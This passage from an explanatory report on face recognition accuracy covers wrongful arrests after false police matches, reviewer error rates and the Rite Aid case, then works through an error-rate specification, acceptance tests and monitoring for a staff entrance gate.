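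The department had a written rule only for this last step. Its policy called search results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own identification. But it did not specify what evidence they needed, so an officer could treat the line-up as enough. Detroit and Indiana have a rule that is easier to check, which bars police from making an arrest based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo line-up.

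### Why the line-up added so little

A line-up is useful evidence if a witness is much more likely to pick the suspect when he is guilty than when he is innocent. In an invented example, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time and an innocent one who fits a general description 10 percent of the time, so a pick has a likelihood ratio of 6. But face recognition selects people because they look like the culprit. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the pick is almost worthless. The problem is general because the police choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect rather than the culprit, so the lookalike is usually the closest match to the witness's memory.

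In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs. Officers also overlooked visible differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for.

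### The count so far

In July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known cases in the United States in which police wrongly arrested someone after relying on an incorrect face recognition result. Two cases reported that autumn bring the total to at least 17. Other counts are lower. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives at least nine as of March 2026, when the ACLU's list would already have had 13 names.

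One of the autumn cases is in Kentucky, where Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who arrested him for check fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. His department, like the one in Jacksonville Beach, had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

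Three of the cases that came to light or went to court in 2026 involve the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The office ran the search that led to Dillon, and it had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina over a stolen vehicle. Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), and nearly three months according to the ACLU. He lost his job, his home and custody of his children. In the third case, a deputy arrested a father of two, whom reporters call Nick, in a child sex sting. The arrest cost him $45,000, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

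Three cases from one office could mean that its practice is unusually poor, or that local reporters and lawyers started looking for others after the first one.

### The reviewer's error rate

The people who check a face recognition system's results also make errors, although police forces often cite these checks when the software is criticized. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could tell if the person in a probe image appeared on a list of candidates that software had drawn from a large database of passport photographs. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adults' faces and more than 60 percent of the time with children's. Passport officers who used the system daily at work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points, which fits the average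 error rate of roughly 30 percent that the ACLU cites for professional examiners on simulated searches.

Those were passport photographs, so the results do not give an error rate for security camera images, but they show that practice alone may not make someone a good reviewer.

The number of wrong identifications depends on the algorithm and the reviewer together. Let p be the share of candidate lists that include the right person, a the chance that the reviewer picks a wrong face from such a list, and b the chance that the reviewer picks anyone from a list without the right person. Then

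wrong identifications per search = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches, and the person they are looking for is in the gallery in 600 of them. The table compares two algorithms and two reviewers, using invented error rates.

| Enrolled people the algorithm lists | Reviewer's a and b | Wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% and 30% | 192 |
| 99% | 10% and 30% | 181 |
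| 90% | 5% and 10% | 73 |
| 99% | 5% and 10% | 70 |

The better algorithm helps little here, because most of the wrong identifications come from the 400 searches for people who are not in the gallery. But if it finds more convincing lookalikes and b rises from 30 to 40 percent, the first reviewer makes 222 wrong identifications instead of 192. According to FAS, reviewers may be unable to correct the software's errors, because the software is often more accurate than they are and its errors occur on difficult cases. The specification should therefore limit the error rate of the software and its reviewers together, measured on lists with and without the right person.

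Sometimes nobody can say which software or reviewer was involved. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Police in those two counties could not have allowed for the software's error rate, because they had not been told that software was used.

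### Rite Aid

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in its stores. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later sued the company. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked either of its two suppliers for accuracy test results. The first supplier's contract expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid also ran a pilot in a few stores, but did not measure the rate of false alerts before expanding.

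Under Rite Aid's image quality rules, enrolled photographs were supposed to show an evenly lit face from the front, with a neutral expression and no glasses. But the company did not enforce these rules, and it trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Staff enrolled blurred and badly lit pictures, including photographs of video monitors.

A single bad photograph could cause a large share of the errors. In May 2020, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx enrolled an image that triggered over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 percent of all the chain's alerts. More than 99 percent of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". Rite Aid still kept the image in its database. An average false alert rate would not reveal such a fault, so a watchlist owner should also count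 alerts per enrolled photograph and remove any photograph that repeatedly causes false alerts.

Rite Aid staff were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they didn't for about two thirds of them, so the false alert rate can't be determined. If a store gets 300 alerts and staff record 100 outcomes, 40 of them wrong, the share of false alerts could be anywhere from 13 to 80 percent. The FTC identified likely errors by comparing the times and locations of alerts. Over 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same enrolled person in a distant store that one person could hardly have caused both. Rite Aid could have run this check without knowing who any of the customers were.

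Rite Aid's face recognition alerts generally did not show the similarity score, and its training did not cover how to compare faces. After the system matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", staff asked her to leave and called the police. Staff at another store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators have since banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores, according to FAS.

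### Why incident records give no error rate

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Dillon's case, if the allegations are true, refutes any claim that a "leads only" policy reliably prevents arrests based on a false match. It cannot show how often such arrests happen. The number of known cases is

known cases = searches × share that lead to a wrongful arrest × share of those that become public.

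Only the number of wrongful arrests that became public is known, and the rate of wrongful arrests per search can't be calculated from that alone. Fifteen public cases could come from a million searches and 30 wrongful arrests, half of which became public. They could equally come from 100,000 searches and 300 wrongful arrests, one in 20 of which became public. The rate per search is 100 times higher in the second scenario.

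Many errors probably stay hidden because defendants never learn that the police used face recognition. The AI Incident Database describes 2,500 searches by Miami police between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Less than 7 percent of defendants were told that the technology had been used. Arrests that did not lead to a conviction cannot be used to count errors, because prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

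Even cases that become public may take years to do so. For 12 of the people on the ACLU's list, the complaint gives both the month of the arrest and the month of the first public report. The median gap is about nine months, and the longest, for Kimberlee Williams, is almost five years. A low count for 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that few such arrests happened that year. Official lists may not help identify these cases. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Jacksonville keep a list of officers whose testimony is suspect, but left off the deputy who arrested Nick because the list generally covers dishonesty, not mistakes.

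Records of success have the same weakness. According to FAS, New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, but that number does not show how many of those arrested were guilty.

Auditors can examine searches that nobody has complained about. Police inspectors in England and Wales, who warned in November 2026 that searches after a crime risk wrongful arrests, have this access. To estimate how often a search leads to the arrest of the wrong person, an auditor would draw a random sample of arrests that followed a search and check each one against independent evidence. If all 300 arrests in a sample were of the right person, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The police would first have to keep the probe, the candidate list, the software version and the reviewer's choice for every search.

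### Accuracy and permission

Some critics would object to police face recognition even if it never made a mistake. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police use "whether it is fully accurate or not" and that governments should ban such use. The ACLU counts at least 20 US jurisdictions that have done so. Greater accuracy makes the technology worse for people who object to the police being able to identify anyone in a crowd.

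A specification cannot answer this objection, because it sets how well a system must perform, not whether anyone should be allowed to use it. A system could meet every limit on its error rates and still be an unacceptable way to watch a political protest. Guariglia also argues that officers routinely ignore the rule that a match is only a lead, which is a claim about performance that an audit could test. Legislators undecided about a ban need both kinds of argument, but they should not accept a good test result as an answer to the objection that the system should not be used at all.

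## A specification worked through for one system

Several official documents set error limits for face recognition. Each covers a particular use, so a buyer can borrow figures from them but has to write the rest of the specification.

### What existing rules require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover logging in to online services. They allow face recognition only together with something the user holds, such as a security key, partly because a face is not a secret. The FMR must be 1 in 10,000 or lower for every demographic group, at one fixed threshold. The previous version allowed up to 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

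The guidelines recommend, but do not require, an FNMR below 5 percent and a success rate below 7 percent for fake faces. A system with an FNMR of 6 percent could therefore still comply. The service must always offer a way to log in without biometrics. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system detects fakes well enough, the service must wait at least 30 seconds before allowing each new attempt.

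The FIDO Alliance's limits for comparing a selfie with an identity document are closer to what a staff entrance needs. Under the January 2025 edition, people count as rejected if the system never gets a usable image of them. NIST's FNMR leaves those people out, so a 5 percent limit is stricter in the FIDO test. Laboratories also test the system against 14 kinds of fake. That edition only required suppliers to document their protections against injected video, but the Alliance has since added requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved*.

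The same edition gives two false accept limits for one level of another programme, which certifies the biometric components of login devices. The limit is 1 percent in a table but 1 in 10,000 in the text. The table is probably right, because laboratories test this level on 25 people, who form only 300 pairs, too few to test a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, gives error limits for passport gates in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control Systems* (2015). The false accept rate must be 0.1 percent or lower, and at the threshold that achieves this, the false reject rate should not exceed 5 percent. Frontex advises border agencies to have an independent laboratory measure the error rates rather than rely only on the supplier's figures or standard settings.

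| Use | False matches | Genuine users rejected | Successful fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online login (US) | At most 1 in 10,000 in every group | Under 5%, recommended | Under 7%, recommended |
| Selfie against a document's chip (FIDO, stricter level) | Under 1 in 3,000 | Under 5% | At most 7% for each type, under 4% overall |
| Passport gate (EU guidance) | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 5%, recommended | No figure |
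| High-risk AI system (EU law) | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The EU also sets error limits for its Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers from outside the EU. For searches that combine fingerprints and faces, the limits are an FNIR of 1 percent and an FPIR of 0.1 percent, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry Exit System*. An EU agency measures performance at least once a month.

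### The EU's AI Act

The last row of the table refers to Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains no error limits. In the instructions for use, suppliers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used. They must also protect the system against adversarial examples "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. For a buyer, the main problem is that a supplier could declare an FNMR of 8 percent and call it appropriate.

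The Act classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk. Systems in this category identify people by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance. *Recital 17* excludes from this category systems that only confirm a claimed identity, including those that do so to control access to premises.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of which systems are high-risk. Identifying a burglar from a security camera image is high-risk. A passport gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport's chip is not, but it becomes high-risk if it also searches a criminal database. A camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans is not high-risk, because people step in front of it to get in. This is hard to reconcile with the passport gate that searches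 a criminal database, since travellers step in front of a camera too. A buyer who plans to add a watchlist to an entrance should therefore get legal advice first.

The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists access control for secure areas of company offices as outside the high-risk category. On this reading, Article 15 would not apply to the staff entrance below. The duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems either. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

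### The specification

Suppose a company has 1,200 employees at one site. Each has a card with a printed photograph and a chip that stores a copy of the photograph. At the staff entrance, the employee holds the card to a reader and looks at a camera, and the gate opens if the system matches the face to the photograph in the chip. All the limits below are illustrative.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
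| 1. Purpose | The gate stops people from entering with someone else's card. It does not search for anyone or record working hours. |
| 2. Boundary | The system consists of the card reader, camera, lamps, software (with version numbers), threshold, gate and staffed desk. Separate specifications cover forged cards and people who slip in behind an employee. |
| 3. Users | All employees aged 18 or over who agree to take part. The company takes the card photographs itself and replaces them every five years. Employees with a twin of the same sex also enter a PIN. |
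| 4. Capture envelope | Height of 140 to 200 cm, head turned by at most 15°, at least 90 pixels between the eyes, and facial brightness between two stated values. Clear glasses and headscarves allowed, but not masks or sunglasses. |
| 5. False matches | FMR of at most 1 in 100,000 overall, and at most 1 in 10,000 in each of 50 groups by sex, age and region of birth. |
| 6. Misses | FNMR of at most 1% overall, and at most 3% in each of six groups by sex and skin tone and at each edge of the capture envelope. |
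| 7. Failures to acquire | No usable image in at most 2% of first attempts. After two attempts, the gate refuses at most 2% of genuine employees, whatever the reason. |
| 8. Attacks | Printed photographs, screens, masks, glasses with a computed pattern, and injected video each succeed in at most 7% of transactions. The card stops working after two refused transactions in a row. |
| 9. Threshold | 0.58 on the scale of the named software version, for everyone. Only the head of security may change it, with the data protection officer's written consent. |
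| 10. Fallback | Refused employees go to the desk and enter a PIN, and at least 95% get in within three minutes. Employees who decline face recognition use a card and PIN. At most 5% of people with someone else's card get past the desk. |

The height range and the 90 pixels come from Frontex. Many wheelchair users would be below 140 cm, so this capture envelope could exclude some of the users in clause 3. The company needs to add a second, lower camera or let them use a card and PIN.

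Clause 3 requires a PIN from employees with a same-sex twin because the software would probably accept the twin. At US twin birth rates, this would apply to about 24 of the 1,200 employees. The FMR limits exclude twins for the same reason. The company takes the card photographs itself so that nobody can supply a morph.

Clause 5 uses the 50 groups in NIST's table of false match rates, because the company cannot measure these rates itself. Clause 6 uses skin tone, because volunteers can test on site how well the gate's camera exposes their faces.

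Clause 8 lists only impersonation attacks. Dodging is pointless here, because the gate stays shut for someone the system does not recognise.

Under these limits, fakes are also a greater risk than chance false matches. A thief with a stolen card has two transactions of two attempts each before the card stops working. In a group at the FMR limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false match in four independent attempts is about 1 in 2,500. With a fake that succeeds in 7 percent of transactions, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.93², or 13.5 percent. If thieves tried this with 50 stolen cards a year, about seven a year would get in with fakes, compared with one every 50 years by chance. The thief can also copy the photograph printed on the card to make a fake. Money for improvements should therefore go to the fake detector before a lower FMR.

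### Acceptance tests

Each clause needs a test with a pass mark that the company and the supplier agree on in advance. The statistical pass marks below use 95 percent confidence.

| Clause | The system passes if | Can the company test this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | An auditor finds no search function and no component missing from the list | Yes |
| 3 | Every card photograph is less than five years old, and every employee has a choice of entry methods | Yes |
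| 4 | Images of the shortest and tallest volunteers meet the limits on a bright morning and at night | Yes |
| 5, overall | 300,000 independent comparisons produce no false match | No |
| 5, groups | 30,000 independent comparisons in each group produce no false match | No |
| 6, overall | 1,000 independent mated attempts produce at most 4 errors | Yes |
| 6, groups and edges | 210 people in each group and at each edge produce at most 2 errors | Edges only |
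| 7 | 1,000 employees produce at most 12 first attempts without a usable image and at most 12 final refusals | Yes |
| 8 | 43 independent attempts with each kind of attack all fail | Printed photographs and screens only |
| 9 | The gate opens for stored scores at or above 0.58 and for none below, and rejects threshold changes from other accounts | Yes |
| 10 | None of 60 testers with borrowed cards gets past the desk, and none of 60 refused employees waits more than three minutes | Yes |

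#### Misses and refusals

For the overall FNMR, 1,000 employees each use the gate once on an ordinary working day, and the tester counts first attempts only. One attempt per person keeps the attempts close to independent. If the true FNMR were exactly 1 percent, the chance of at most four errors would be

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000 − k) = 0.029.

C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 1,000 attempts fail. The result is below 5 percent, so four errors support the claim that the system meets the limit. Allowing five errors would raise the chance to 6.6 percent, which is too high. Some employees may produce no usable image on their first attempt, which leaves fewer comparisons, but the pass mark of four still works if at least 920 remain.

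A system with a true FNMR of 0.5 percent would pass only 44 percent of the time, while one with a true FNMR of 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. A supplier who knows this will probably ask for a larger test, but the company has only 1,200 employees.

The test for clause 7 can use the same visits. Each time the gate stays shut, the tester records why, so that a strict quality check cannot lower the FNMR unnoticed. At the limit of 2 percent, the gate could send 24 employees to the desk each day if everyone enters once.

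The edge tests repeat the measurement in the dimmest and brightest permitted light, and with the head turned 15 degrees. One test should combine the turned head with the dimmest light.

The group tests require 210 people in each of six groups, or 1,260 in total, which is more than the whole workforce. If the company employs only 60 women with dark skin, testing all 60 without an error would show only that their FNMR is below about 5 percent. The company could recruit volunteers and give them test cards, or ask for results from a laboratory that tested the same camera and software. NIST's figures for misses are less useful here because they come from airport cameras.

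This test would require employees to report their own skin tone, which raises data protection questions. The EU's July 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The company should check whether its test qualifies before collecting any data.

#### False matches

After the test for clause 6, the company has live images of 1,000 employees. It can compare each one with everyone else's card photograph, which gives 999,000 comparisons between 499,500 pairs of people. These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in many of them. If there are no false matches, counting only 500 pairs with no person in common gives an upper bound on the FMR of 1 in 167. Treating all the pairs as independent would give 1 in 166,500, which meets the overall limit, but the company cannot assume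 that independence. It therefore cannot rely on this test alone to show that the system meets the limit.

The test is too small to assess individual groups. A group of 60 employees forms 1,770 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a test with no false matches would only show that the group's FMR is below 1 in 590.

NIST's results can fill much of this gap. Its table for 50 groups uses a threshold that gives an overall FMR of about 1 in 33,000. An algorithm that meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 for every group at that threshold also meets it at the stricter threshold for 1 in 100,000. The Innovatrics algorithm in Grother's example would not qualify on this evidence, since its FMR for the worst group was 1 in 72. Its supplier would have to provide group results at a stricter threshold and show that the FNMR stayed within the limits set for FNMR.

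NIST measured those rates on good portraits, while the gate compares a card photograph with a live image. The company can check for a large difference by using a much lower threshold in an offline test. Suppose the supplier's table gives an FMR of 1 in 1,000 at a threshold of 0.40. If the pairs follow the same rules on sex, age and origin as those in the table, the 999,000 comparisons should produce about 1,000 false matches, enough to measure the rate reasonably well. If they produce 3,000, the table does not fit the gate. Agreement at 0.40 does not prove agreement at 0.58, but it is a useful check that a small company can carry out.

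#### Attacks, threshold and fallback

Staff can test attacks that use printed photographs and screens, with pictures of 43 employees and several printers and devices. Realistic masks are expensive, and patterned glasses require someone who can compute the pattern, so the company needs a laboratory report on these attacks. The report has to cover the same camera, fake detector and recognition software as the gate uses. A FIDO certificate for a phone app would not be enough, because the gate has a different camera.

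For injected video, an auditor can check that the camera's cable runs through a locked housing and that the software accepts images only from that camera. NIST's guidelines require similar protection when a central computer compares the faces. These checks do not give a success rate, so the company also needs laboratory tests with many injection tools. An international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 25456, was almost two years from maturity in February 2026, according to Biometric Update.

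The test of clause 9 should include a stored pair that scores exactly 0.58. For clause 10, the testers with borrowed cards should be strangers to the desk staff and should behave as a thief would, for example by claiming to have forgotten the PIN. A thief who fails at the gate will try the desk next, so a careless guard can let in someone the gate correctly rejected.

### When to test again

A new software version requires a new threshold and a repeat of the tests for clauses 5 to 9. The contract should stop the supplier from installing updates remotely without the company's approval. The supplier can provide new benchmark results for clause 5, but the company still has to repeat the offline check with its own images.

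A new camera or lamp, or a new window near the gate, changes the images even if the software stays the same, so the company should repeat the tests for clauses 4, 6 and 7 and the offline check for false matches. After a camera change, it should also repeat the attack tests, because the detector for fakes may depend on details that only the old camera recorded.

Hiring more people does not by itself raise the FMR, because the gate compares each face with only one card. But a change in the mix of employees can change the error rates, so the company should repeat the relevant parts of clauses 5 and 6 if it opens a night shift or recruits many people from a group it has barely tested.

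When researchers or criminals develop a new attack, the company should add it to clause 8 and test the gate against it, even if nothing at the gate has changed. A new purpose requires a new specification. If the company also wanted the gate to look for banned visitors, the new specification would need limits on FPIR and FNIR, and the system's legal status might change.

#### What to log

For every attempt, the log should contain the time, the gate, the software version, the threshold, the similarity score, the results of the quality check and the fake detector, and the decision. For every refusal, the desk should add whether the person turned out to be the card's owner, because otherwise the company cannot tell a wrongly refused owner from a thief. The company should delete the images after a short, fixed period and keep the scores only as long as it needs them for monitoring.

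A sudden rise in refusals is easy to see in such a log. If the gate normally refuses employees 0.5 percent of the time, 6,000 entries a week produce about 30 refusals. Chance alone would usually move that number by five or six, so 50 refusals in a week would justify checking the lamps and the camera. If a few employees account for most of the refusals in the log, new card photographs may solve the problem.

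False matches are harder to monitor, because the log records a successful impostor as the card's owner. Frontex recommends a method that doesn't require catching any impostors. The gate temporarily keeps the reference photographs from the last ten passports, without names, and compares each new traveller's live image with all ten. The system records the scores and deletes the live image and the oldest photograph. It has to leave out comparisons of a traveller with their own photograph, which can occur when someone tries twice.

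Frontex recommends at least 30,000 such comparisons to measure a false accept rate of 0.1 percent, which fits the rule of 30. The company's gate, with 1,200 entries a day and ten comparisons per entry, would reach that number in three days. Measuring an FMR of 1 in 100,000 equally well would take 3 million comparisons, or 250 working days. By then, the same employees would have been compared with each other's photographs many times, so the comparisons would be far from independent. The method can reveal a serious fault within days but cannot replace the benchmark evidence for clause 5.

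Frontex advises agencies to monitor error rates continuously or at least periodically, for example once a year. For this entrance, reviewing refusals weekly and repeating the full local tests yearly would be reasonable.

### Comparison with a published assessment

Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, has publicly described how it evaluated face recognition products that run on small devices instead of powerful servers. It built test images to imitate the client's conditions, ran the same tests on products from several suppliers, and included presentation attacks. It also compared results by gender and skin colour and looked for the causes of misses and false alarms. These tests correspond roughly to clauses 4 to 8.

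The published description gives no error rates, thresholds, sample sizes or pass marks. The client's report on each product's strengths and weaknesses may include them, but an outsider cannot tell whether any product was good enough, or repeat the test on another one. An outsider could do both with the staff entrance specification if the company published its results with the limits.

Resaro notes that some suppliers do not sell the algorithm they sent to NIST, so the contract should require confirmation that the evidence for clause 5 applies to the installed version. Resaro also describes its results as a snapshot and suggests evaluating the system again after a major upgrade, much like the retests above.

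The specification sets no limit on how long the software takes to decide. Resaro tested this and found that buyers face a trade-off between detection speed and accuracy. Frontex recommends at most one second for each comparison, and the company could add that limit to clause 7. The company would have to measure speed and accuracy at the same settings, or a supplier could use a fast setting for one test and an accurate setting for the other.
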